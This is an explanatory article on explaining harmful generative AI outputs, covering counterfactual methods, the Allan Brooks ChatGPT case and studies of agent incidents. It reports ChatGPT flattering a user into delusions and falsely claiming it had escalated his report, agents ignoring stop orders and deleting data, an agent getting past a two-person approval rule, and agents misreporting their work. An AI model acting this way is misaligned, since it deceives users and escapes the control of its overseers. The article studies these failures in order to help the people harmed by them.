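# What explanations users need when generative AI produces unintended or harmful outputs

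## Harmful outputs, explanations and who needs them

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound, computer code or actions in response to a request. Chatbots and image generators are familiar examples. Agents, a newer kind, take actions such as editing files or making purchases to reach a goal the user sets. All of these systems sometimes produce things nobody asked for, and some of their outputs hurt people. The people affected usually want an explanation, meaning a statement of what caused the output, in a form that helps them do something about it.

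Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have worked for decades on explaining what AI systems do. They developed most of their methods for systems that make one decision at a time, such as whether to approve a loan. These methods only partly carry over to generative systems because of how those systems produce outputs.

### How an output comes about

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot how long she has to return a coat, and the reply gives sixty days when the limit is thirty. The mistake could have arisen at several points.

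Her question, the prompt, is only part of the text the model receives. The shop's software puts a system prompt before it, which contains standing instructions that customers ordinarily never see, and adds the earlier turns of the conversation. A system prompt can affect every reply. The one for the former "Nerdy" personality of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, appears in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) and includes an instruction to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". If the shop's system prompt contains last year's returns policy, that caused the wrong answer.

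The software may also fetch documents. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, describes the usual arrangement, in which a controlling program runs a search and pastes the results into the prompt under an instruction such as "Answer based on the following content:". An outdated web page can then lead to a wrong answer even when the model works as its developer intended.

All this text goes into the model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. They then refine it with chosen examples, rewards for desirable outputs and penalties for undesirable ones. If many shops in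 the training text allow sixty days, "sixty" may be a likely answer whatever this shop's policy is.

What the network puts out is a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This drawing is sampling. Write c for everything in the input and t₁, t₂, t₃ for the tokens of the reply:

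P(reply | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × P(t₃ | c, t₁, t₂) × …

The weights determine each factor, c contains the prompt, the system prompt and any retrieved text, and the choice of each token involves chance. Each token becomes part of the conditions for the next, so an unusual choice early on can change the rest of the reply. Diffusion image generators instead start from random noise, which is where chance comes in, and remove it step by step, guided by the user's text.

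Switching off the randomness does not guarantee the same reply to the same prompt, even though at "temperature 0" the program always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

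The replies varied because the server was also handling other people's requests. It processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. When the researchers kept the order constant, all 1,000 replies matched, though in a separate speed test the modified software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. A reply can therefore depend partly on how busy the server was, which users cannot look up. Rounding can affect the substance of an answer as well as its wording. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, reports that in models that write out a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning text before the answer), small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different reasoning and change how often the model is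 right.

Finally, the model is part of a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes models such as GPT-5 from systems such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Many systems include a filter that should block harmful inputs or outputs, so a harmful output may also mean that the filter missed it or that the system has none.

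### Unintended and harmful are different things

An unintended output is one that the user did not ask for or the developer did not mean the system to produce. It can be harmless. For example, from GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. By OpenAI's count, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. Some people found this charming and others tiresome.

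A harmful output damages somebody's interests, whether or not anyone intended it. In late 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, made scores of fake images that sexualised women and sometimes children. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it. Users obtained the images with simple text prompts, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). Grok produced what its users requested, and the images harmed the people shown in them.

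The wrong returns deadline is both unintended and harmful once the customer sends her coat back too late. The category affects what needs explaining. With the goblins, the question is why the behaviour appeared at all. The sexualised Grok images were made on request, so their cause is clear, but the people in them would want to know why nothing in the system stopped the images from being made.

### The loan refusal

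The stock example in the older literature is a bank's computer turning down a loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) sets out three aims for an explanation from the applicant's position. It should help the person understand why the system reached the decision, give grounds to contest it, and show what would have to change to get the desired result in future. The paper argues that the EU's data protection law offers little support for any of these aims, and that a company could serve all three without disclosing the system's internal logic.

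They used counterfactual explanations, which give a smallest change to the input that would have changed the result. For example, a rejected loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. More formally, the system is a function f that takes values x (income, debts, the sum requested) and returns a result p. A counterfactual explanation gives other values x′, as close to x as possible, for which f returns the result the applicant wanted.

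Someone can find x′ by trying other inputs, without looking inside the system. The statement's truth also doesn't depend on whether the lender's reasoning is sound. Even if income were a poor predictor of repayment, an income of £45,000 would still have secured this loan from this system.

Which change counts as "as close as possible" depends on how closeness is measured, though. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, cite another refused loan application, which would have been approved if the applicant had asked for $16,000 less. An applicant can ask for a smaller loan right away, but raising their income by half may take years or never happen. Wachter and colleagues left open how to measure closeness and suggested that several counterfactuals would often be more helpful than the nearest one alone, partly because some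 facts about a person are easier to change than others. Researchers use "recourse" for a change that a person can make and that would alter the outcome.

### Why generated output is harder

A loan refusal is one bit of information, but Schneider points out that a generated text or picture runs to thousands or millions of bits. A user could ask about any aspect of it, such as the tone, a false date or a face in the corner, so "Why did it produce this?" has no single answer until the user says which aspect is the problem. Goethals and colleagues choose one characteristic, such as toxicity, and use a classifier to score each output for it. The model and the classifier together then behave somewhat like the loan system. This only works for harms that a classifier can recognise, so it would miss a wrong returns deadline, which looks just like a right one.

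Variation from run to run also complicates counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation states that a changed input would have changed the result, but a generative system might have produced a different result from the same input. Suppose a prompt leads to an abusive reply one time in five. A user who deletes a word, tries again and gets a polite reply has learned very little, because the original prompt had an 80% chance of producing a polite reply anyway. It is more sensible to compare two probabilities, P(abusive | x) for the original prompt and P(abusive | x′) for the edited one, and estimating them requires running both prompts many times.

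Harmful outputs are harder to explain in conversations, where the cause may lie ten turns back, and with agents there may be no single output to explain. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, treat an agent's run as a trajectory of states, actions and observations in which one early misreading can derail every later step. On two sets of agent tasks, they tested standard attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to a result. The scores showed which broad kinds of behaviour were associated with success, but did not reliably show which rule a particular failed run had broken. Using a language model to check the run's log against a list of rules worked better, although the model's own errors can affect the diagnosis. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, also build their explanations from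 the record of what the agent did.

The last difficulty is that several companies may share responsibility for an output. A bank can usually find out what its loan system took into account, but a generative product may involve data suppliers, the maker of the underlying model, a firm that adapted it and the business whose name is on the screen. In the returns example, the shop is the deployer, the company that offers the model in a product or service, and it probably rents the model from a developer it has no power over. An investigator would have to ask, as Schneider does, whether the fault came from the training procedure, the data or the model, and if it came from the data, whose data it was. Outsiders mostly cannot check, because the makers of the most widely used commercial models withhold both the internals and the training data.

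### What to ask of an explanation

Based on these difficulties, Schneider listed qualities that explanations of generative AI should have. Verifiability means that the explanation helps the reader check the output, for example by linking to the shop's returns page rather than merely sounding sure. Lineage is a record of where data, models and processes came from, so that someone can trace a fault to the company responsible.

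However, security and commercial concerns give companies reasons, some of them legitimate, to explain less than they could. In a study of price negotiations between people and a language model, participants asked the model for its decision criteria and then used them to get better deals. Competitors can also train cheaper models on a developer's outputs, and outputs that include the model's reasoning are even better training material.

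That survey dates from 2024 and deliberately excluded how to evaluate explanations and how people use them. Later surveys cover some of this. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explaining one output from understanding the model's inner workings, and discusses at length whether recipients can use the explanation. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a review of user studies, finds that definitions of explainability still refer to "the user" as though all users had the same needs and abilities. Progress on the tools is harder to judge from this literature. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026) calls them "still far from optimal", but it bases this on one earlier review, and Schneider used nearly the same words two years before.

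The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations is older than Schneider's list and matters more than anything on it. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces its reader. For example, a ChatGPT user in 2026 who asked why a reply about tax mentioned goblins might have been told that a playful image makes a dry subject easier to remember. That explanation is plausible but not faithful, because OpenAI found that the cause was a training reward that had favoured metaphors with creatures in them. Nothing in the conversation would have shown this to the user.

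Generative systems are unusually good at producing plausible but wrong explanations because they are built to produce fluent text. A chain of thought looks like a record of what caused an output, but Chaduvula and colleagues warn that such text is self-reported and can differ from what actually drove the behaviour. IBM's *Unexplainable output risk for AI*, an entry in the company's catalogue of AI risks, notes that wrong explanations might lead people to trust a system too much. Asking users whether an explanation satisfied them does not reveal whether it was wrong, because a convincing false explanation will satisfy them too.

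### Five questions, and who can answer them

The three aims of Wachter and colleagues suit someone facing a decision that an institution has made about her. A person on the wrong end of a generated output often has a vaguer problem and needs to ask more:

1. What happened? The customer needs to establish that the deadline was wrong, and what exactly she and the chatbot wrote.
2. What caused it? The candidates are the ones above: her wording, the system prompt, a retrieved page, the weights, the draw of the tokens, a filter.
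3. Will it recur? If the cause was a rare draw, perhaps seldom. If it was an old policy in the system prompt, then for every customer until somebody edits it.
4. What can I change? Possibly her wording. Possibly nothing except where she looks for the answer.
5. Who can repair it? Whoever controls the part at fault, and often she cannot tell who that is.

Answers to the first two questions help users understand a result, and an answer to the fourth helps them change it. To contest it, they need answers to the first, second and fifth, because a complaint needs facts and a recipient. None of the three aims covers whether the problem will happen again. A loan system with fixed rules will refuse the same application again, so people had little need to ask. An answer to one question can also leave the others open. A customer who is told "The model sometimes makes mistakes" has a true answer but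 still doesn't know what went wrong this time or whom to write to.

People differ greatly in what they can see and do about all this.

| | Can usually see | Can usually do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Their own prompts and the replies | Reword, run it again, check elsewhere, complain |
| Affected third party | The finished output, if it reaches them | Complain to the deployer, a platform or a regulator |
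| Deployer | The system prompt, retrieved documents, its own filters and logs | Edit any of these, switch models, withdraw the feature |
| Developer | The weights, the training data and the record of training | Retrain, change rewards or data, add safeguards |

Third parties are in the worst position. A woman who finds a fake picture of herself did not write the prompt and may never learn who did, so an explanation in terms of the prompt gives her nothing to change. Some laws include a right to an explanation, but she will generally need the picture taken down first. Deployers can fix only some faults themselves. The shop can correct its returns page within the hour, but if the fault is in the model's weights, it has to wait for the developer. Where one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, people have only one company to complain to.

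Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, measured some of this difference in a survey of 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it or build with it, and 56 policymakers. Among users, 28% said current transparency practices met their needs "very well", compared with 53% of builders. In all three groups, system prompts and training data, either of which can cause a bad output, were among the items with the largest gaps between how important people thought they were and how available people thought they were.

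The survey covered transparency in general and recorded what people believed was available, so some of the shortfall may be information that exists but that users have never come across. Only 29% of users knew of or had used system cards, developers' documents describing a system and its known risks, compared with 73% of builders. Users who knew of system cards also rated them less useful than builders did.

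## How users are left unable to act

Before users can use an explanation of a harmful output, they have to notice that something is wrong. They may then want to find the cause, stop the harm, undo it, and tell someone who can keep it from happening again. People get stuck at each of these steps, and one man whose conversations with ChatGPT are unusually well documented got stuck at nearly all of them.

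### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, an Ontario entrepreneur, that he had made a world-changing discovery, and he believed this for much of May 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts, which run to over a million words, with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He found that ChatGPT's replies had built up several delusions: that the world's fate was in Brooks's hands, that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet's security, and that signals from his future self showed he couldn't die.

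Much of the day-by-day detail comes from Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI, so it is one side's account, although it quotes the chats at length. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 for things like emails and recipes. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi in simple terms. When he shared his own ideas about numbers, the replies praised them, named his theory "chronoarithmics" and claimed that it could break the encryption that protects payments. Brooks allegedly spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days. He used it to draft warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and others.

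Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times in four weeks, according to the complaint. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, the reply began "Not even remotely crazy". On 19 May he mentioned that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania, and ChatGPT listed reasons why he was not deluded. One was that he had asked for peer review and expert opinion, so his attempts to check the theory became evidence for it. He finally got a reality check from a different chatbot, Google's Gemini. When he described the discoveries to it, Gemini put the chances of their being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)".

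Brooks then asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI so that the company could fix the behaviour for other people. ChatGPT said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he asked whether that was true, ChatGPT claimed that his distress had set off an automatic flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status, and ChatGPT said the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler by email that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review and cannot see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

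OpenAI's support team also gave Brooks little help. He wrote to them about "a deeply troubling experience" and offered full transcripts. After some automated messages, he got a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the Trust & Safety or legal team. The next message was a general one about hallucination (a model's confident falsehoods) and advised him to click thumbs-down on bad responses. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and again got no reply that engaged with the details. According to the complaint, a support agent eventually wrote that the case "goes beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". The agent did not name a cause in the passage the complaint quotes.

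Brooks also never saw how OpenAI's own safety classifiers would rate his conversations. Adler later ran them over the transcripts. In one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT, they flagged 83% of its messages for over-validating Brooks, 86% for unwavering agreement and 91% for affirming his uniqueness. These results show that software could detect the pattern, but not that OpenAI was running the classifiers on Brooks's chats in May 2025 or that anyone there saw a warning. The rates also varied between conversations, and we can't infer from them how often the classifiers would flag an ordinary friendly chat.

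### The lawsuit

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Los Angeles in 2025. His lawyers' page on the case, Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, lists the claims as defective design, failure to warn, negligence and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law.

Brooks alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model he was using, to hold people's attention through flattery, a humanlike manner and a memory of earlier chats. He also alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing short to release the model sooner. He claims the company could have stopped the conversations, since ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics, and that its safeguards either failed or were not in use.

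One inference in the complaint looks weak. After Brooks's delusion ended, ChatGPT listed what he had been through, including skipped meals and calls to security agencies. His lawyers treat the list as a sign that OpenAI was aware of his condition, but ChatGPT could have compiled it from what Brooks had typed, without anyone at the company knowing.

The case is still at an early stage. On 3 February 2026, a judge granted a request, which OpenAI supported, to coordinate twelve suits against the company, including Brooks's, and paused them until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Neither order decides whether the allegations are true. Families suing OpenAI over deaths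 were still pressing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026).

### Which explanation would have helped him

In mid-May, a technical account of GPT-4o would probably not have helped Brooks. He suspected at times that something was wrong, but he wanted to know whether the theory was true, and he kept asking the system that was misleading him. Each reply depended on the text already in the conversation, which by then included a great deal of agreement. Gemini received only his description. It is also a different model, so the case can't show whether the fresh start or the change of model made the difference.

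The most useful explanation at that stage would have been short and come from outside the chat. In the second week, before Brooks wrote to any security agency, the product could have shown a notice saying that nearly all recent replies in the conversation agreed with him and called him exceptional, that they were not an assessment of his mathematics, and that a mathematician could give him one. This would have described the situation roughly but accurately and told him what he could do about it. He might still have dismissed it, as he dismissed his brother's warning after ChatGPT gave him an answer to it. OpenAI would also have had to keep false alarms rare enough for people to take the notice seriously.

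Once Gemini had led him to stop believing ChatGPT, he needed to know whom to tell. If ChatGPT had said that it could not report anything and given him an address to write to, he would not have spent hours waiting for a review that did not exist. He also needed to know at that point why ChatGPT had misled him. OpenAI had admitted in April that an update had made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic", meaning too ready to flatter and agree. A support agent could have told him this and said whether the same fault was likely to have affected his chats. A full account of the training and the missing safeguards is useful for his lawsuit and for OpenAI's engineers, but it would have come too late to protect him.

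### Two larger collections of failures

Brooks's experience is a single case, and ChatGPT mostly talked to him. Two studies from autumn 2026 cover many more failures, including ones where the system acted on its own.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, started from 3,754 records in two public databases, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They selected records that involved any of 98 agent products, carried an "agentic" tag, or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they read the news reports behind each record and kept it only if the system was an agent, something had gone wrong, and the failure arose between the agent and the people dealing with it. That left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026. They defined "agent" broadly enough to include chatbots, Alexa speakers and Tesla's Autopilot. In 65% of the incidents, a user was involved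 at every step.

The researchers then sorted the incidents by what had failed. They revised their categories over more than sixteen rounds and ended with 12 failure modes. An incident can fall under several modes. The last column gives the cases in which the agent was working largely on its own.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong for the person | Incidents | Agent largely on its own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
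| Unclear agent role | Doesn't know it is an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 88 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | Can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | Can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | Gets more than they asked for | 261 | 91 |
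| Failure goes undetected | Misses an error before it spreads | 152 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | Sees the failure but has no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Tries to stop it or reach a human, without success | 42 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Can't undo it, correct it or get a remedy | 42 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Finds that its behaviour has shifted over time | 56 | 13 |
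| Overextension of delegated authority | Gave permission for one purpose, and it stretched to others | 44 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | Comes to rely on it for support or judgement | 54 | 5 |

The counts reflect what journalists and database editors recorded, which probably favours severe cases, consumer products and English-language news, so they don't measure how often each failure happens. When Wang and colleagues checked a random 280 of the records they had left out, they found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests about 230 missing incidents overall. None of the 23 needed a new category.

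In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and looked for cases where an agent had carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They developed 23 categories of failure, partly by hand and partly with a language model, then used the model to classify all the posts. It identified failures in 4,367 of them. The most common complaint was about agents that kept running without making progress (15% of the failures described), followed by agents that ignored an explicit instruction (13%), departed from the expected plan (12%) or reported work they had not done (10%).

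The researchers then gave 73 experienced users of agents short scenarios based on the posts and asked whether each one had happened to them, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. The sample is narrow, with 45% of participants working in software engineering and another 32% in research. Each person rated five categories, so the results for each category come from 14 to 17 people. The Reddit communities also lean towards programming. When checked against human labels, the language model missed about a third of the failures.

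### Noticing

Mittal and colleagues found that people tended to expect the failures they rated as more severe to be harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. An agent that gets round a security control scored 4.2 out of 5 for severity, while one that asks for permission it doesn't need, which is annoying but easy to notice, scored 1.9.

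These are opinions about written scenarios. Nobody measured whether the participants would catch the same failures in their own work, and people may judge a failure to be worse because they imagine missing it. The survey probably also understates hidden failures, since users can't report failures they don't notice. For example, only 1 of 14 people said that an agent had exposed private information, whereas 13 of 16 had encountered excessive flattery or apology. Yet when the researchers asked all 73 participants to recall a failure, before showing them any scenarios, nobody mentioned flattery. People evidently notice it without considering it a failure, which is roughly the position Brooks was in.

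In many of the 152 undetected failures that Wang and colleagues collected, the faulty output looked just like a correct one. Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment, and an academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. Lovable, a tool that builds websites and apps from a description, generated a login check with reversed logic that let in the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 records of users who had no output to inspect.

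### Learning the cause

Users who notice a failure tend to look for its cause in the output, because they can see it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 960 people in the United States, which used 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot. Some participants saw only the situation, such as asking the chatbot for help with a parking ticket, and had to suggest what might go wrong. Participants were widely aware of failures that appear in a system's output, such as false statements, but often unaware of those that begin earlier, in how developers collect data or decide to release a product. A user who doesn't know that such causes exist is unlikely to ask about them. The sample was probably not typical of the country in its familiarity with generative AI.

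An agent's own report of what it did can be false, even though it is the obvious place to look. One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise. Some products log every action, but the logs are cumbersome to read and aren't arranged around what the user asked for. A participant in the study had learned to check the changed files directly rather than trust the agent's summary. Programmers have standard tools that list every altered line and can restore the old version, but someone whose agent sorts family photographs or answers email mostly has no equivalent.

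A company can also pass on a false cause without meaning to. Customers of Cursor, a coding tool, wrote to its support desk about a login bug. An AI agent signing itself "Sam" replied that the problem was due to a policy of one device per customer. No such policy existed, as Wang and colleagues recount, but the explanation came through an official channel and customers believed it. Some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. The false explanation did more damage than "we don't know yet" would have, because customers left over a rule that didn't exist when they could have waited for a repair.

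### Stopping it

Users often have very little time to act. A Cursor coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with all its backups on the same service, in about nine seconds. No explanation could have helped in that time, but useful information was available earlier. The access token the agent used was meant for managing web domains but could also delete live data. If the company had known this, it could have withheld the token.

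Even when there is time, the stop command may not work. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw begin to mass-delete her Gmail inbox and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. It continued until she reached her computer and shut the process down, and by then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Replit's coding agent likewise deleted a company's database after its user had ordered a freeze on all changes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to people giving such orders in the chat, where a prohibition is just more text for the model to weigh and doesn't block any action.

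Companies can build barriers outside the chat, such as requiring a person's approval, but these can fail too. Amazon required two people to sign off on changes to its live cloud systems. Its Kiro agent got past this rule because it had inherited the access rights of the engineer who assigned it a bug. A service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours, affecting customers who had never dealt with the agent.

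### Undoing it

Wang and colleagues labeled 42 incidents, 6% of their collection, "no effective repair", meaning that people could not undo an action, correct an output or get a meaningful remedy. Victims in some of the other incidents may also have gone without a remedy, because the researchers applied the label only where the reports supported it, and news coverage often stops well before anyone knows whether a repair worked.

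In about half of these cases, an output needed to be corrected, often a false statement about a person. Microsoft's Copilot described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the claims, but they came back three days later. Removing an answer doesn't change what makes the system produce it, and an explanation of the cause could have helped the journalist judge whether a proposed fix was likely to last.

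In the other half of the cases, an agent had taken an action. Google's Antigravity agent was asked to clear one project's temporary files but erased an entire drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the data largely failed. Another agent, while exploring a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list. When its user asked it to reverse this, the user learned that it couldn't restore the person's place. Knowing the cause would not restore the files or the person's place.

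From cases like these, Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how a company deploys an agent, not only on the model inside it. Deployment includes how much the agent does at a stretch without involving a person, whether it involves one before the step that matters, and whether that step can be reversed. In their clearest example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. A version that could only report back would have given him a list of prices.

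The argument is convincing in the egg case, but the study does not test it in general. It does not compare one model's results under several set-ups, though it recommends that others do so. Neither database records how independently an agent was working or whether an approval step existed, so the study judged independence from news reports, and only as low or high. The cases with more independent agents are also mostly recent, which makes it hard to separate the effect of independence from that of newer products.

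If they are even partly right, an explanation that covers only the model is incomplete. "The model misread your request" may accurately explain why Operator bought the eggs, but the journalist would also want to know why it could spend his money without asking. The company that set those permissions can explain and change them.

### Reporting it

Adler mentions another distressed ChatGPT user who, like Brooks, mistook the chatbot for a way to reach OpenAI. He believed he was messaging the company's executives through the chat, and died in an encounter with police in April 2025. Models can also deny abilities they have. A Reddit user in the Mittal and colleagues collection complained that an agent claimed it could not send email even though it was connected to a Gmail account. A chatbot's description of its own abilities is therefore poor evidence of whether a report has reached anyone. Users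 need a reference number or a reply from a person who has evidently read what they wrote.

Adler recommends that companies give their chatbots an up-to-date list of features, regularly test whether the chatbots describe themselves honestly, and staff support teams to handle people in crisis, while conceding that OpenAI gets an enormous number of messages. Mittal and colleagues suggest a simple control for flagging unexpected behaviour as it happens. Both proposals would mainly help users. People harmed by a system they don't use, such as someone who lost her place on a waiting list or whose records leaked from somebody else's app, can't complain through a chat window.

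Many of the participants surveyed by Li and colleagues said government and industry should act on such reports, but many also expected users and the public to draw attention to the risks and help deal with them. The paper also cites a study in which people mostly blamed developers or users when an algorithm caused harm, and another in which Americans gave governments and individuals more responsibility for governing AI than they gave corporations. Brooks did what these respondents expect of users. He eventually noticed the problem, collected the evidence and wrote to the company several times, but it at first replied with advice on changing his nickname.

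## Tracing a harmful output to words in the prompt

The prompt is the one cause of an output that users can both see and change, so an explanation that identifies the words responsible could help them decide what to write next time. Goethals and colleagues developed prompt-counterfactual explanations, which identify minimal parts of a prompt without which the model would have produced a given kind of output less often. The evidence for these explanations comes from running the changed prompts many times. Models can also write such counterfactuals to explain their own outputs, as in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026).

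### Adapting the loan method

Goethals and colleagues had to overcome four obstacles to use the loan method on prompts. The output is complex, so they scored it with a classifier. It also varies from run to run, so they explained a rate or an average. A loan application is a set of facts in no particular order, but a prompt has grammar, so they had to decide whether to test words, sentences or larger pieces. They also had to decide what to put in place of a removed piece, and mostly used underscores, which indicate to the model that something is hidden there.

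Their simplest example is the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog", which they ran 100 times on GPT-2, an old and small model. The stories varied widely in tone but were negative on average. Removing "horrible" made the average positive, so the word explains why the average was negative. Many stories written without it were still negative, though, so asking why the model ever writes a very bleak dog story would have produced a different explanation or none.

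### The algorithm

The user of the algorithm picks a classifier, a number of runs and a threshold. It then works as follows:

1. Run the prompt many times and combine the classifier's scores into one number, such as the share of outputs it labels toxic. Stop if this number is not above the threshold.
2. Mask one word, run the changed prompt equally often and score the outputs in the same way. Do this for each word in turn.
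3. If masking a single word brings the score down to the threshold, return that word as an explanation.
4. Try combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, until there are five explanations or the time runs out.

Let S be the prompt, f the combined score and τ the threshold. A set of words E is an explanation if f(S without E) ≤ τ and no smaller set inside E achieves this. The second condition excludes words that contribute nothing.

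Goethals and colleagues tested the algorithm on two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. For toxicity, they ran 1,000 sentence openings from a public collection through each model 100 times and selected those that most often led to toxic text. They set the threshold at 5 toxic outputs in 100.

One of the selected prompts is an unfinished 17-word sentence stating that the news site Breitbart, under Steve Bannon, published a call to hoist the Confederate flag. The table gives the number of toxic continuations in 100 runs.

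| Prompt | Llama | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 9 | 6 |
| "Under" masked | 0 | – |
| "Bannon" masked | 0 | – |
| "call" masked | 1 | 0 |
| "published" masked | 2 | – |
| "high" masked | 2 | 1 |
| "Confederate" masked | – | 0 |
| "Breitbart" masked | – | 1 |
| "flag" masked | – | 1 |

A dash means only that the word was not among the five explanations returned for that model. Masking it may also have reduced toxicity.

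For one sentence, the first pass needs 100 generations from the original and 100 from each of the 17 masked versions, or 1,800 per model. The algorithm could stop there because it had found five single words. Testing all 136 pairs of words would have taken another 13,600 generations.

### How much of the drop could be luck

Suppose that Llama's true rate of toxic continuations for this prompt is 9% and that masking a word has no effect. About one masked version in ten would still give 5 or fewer toxic outputs by chance. With 17 words, we should expect one or two false explanations, so the threshold alone is a weak test. However, the published counts are well below the threshold. A version with a true rate of 9% would give 2 or fewer toxic outputs only about once in 200 batches, and chance would almost never produce five such results among 17 words.

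The 9 may itself be too high. The researchers chose prompts that had produced a lot of toxic text, which favours prompts that happened to have a bad batch. The algorithm's first step draws a new batch but continues only if that batch is above the threshold, which again favours high counts. A prompt with a true rate of 5% gives 9 or more toxic outputs in about 6% of batches. If that happened here, about two of the 17 masked versions would produce 2 or fewer toxic outputs by chance, and "published" and "high" could be those two. Two zeros would still be unlikely, at roughly 1 in 200.

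Comparing the batches directly with Fisher's exact test gives a similar result. Two batches with the same underlying rate would differ by as much as 9 and 2 about 6% of the time, and by as much as 9 and 0 about 0.3% of the time. Neither figure accounts for these being the lowest of 17 results. The evidence for "Under" and "Bannon" is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for "published" on its own is weak. New batches for the original and the five masked versions, 600 runs in all, would help settle the question.

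Some other results leave no such doubt. OLMo produced toxic text in 24 of 100 runs when given the prompt "A Florida teacher was suspended last month for forcing a". When the word "for" was masked, it produced none.

### When harmless words are causes

"Under" and "for" are inoffensive words. They count as causes here only in the sense that the toxic outputs depended on them, which doesn't mean the user was wrong to write them. Masking any one of several words was enough to prevent the toxic outputs, so they probably depended on the sentence as a whole. Perhaps almost any edit would have prevented them.

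The underscores could also be responsible. A model that continues text may treat a sentence with a gap as part of a quiz or a form, and such text is seldom toxic. Goethals and colleagues got comparable results with a model's own masking symbol, so the choice of marker seems to matter little, but the gap itself could still have an effect. Adding a blank without hiding any word would test this.

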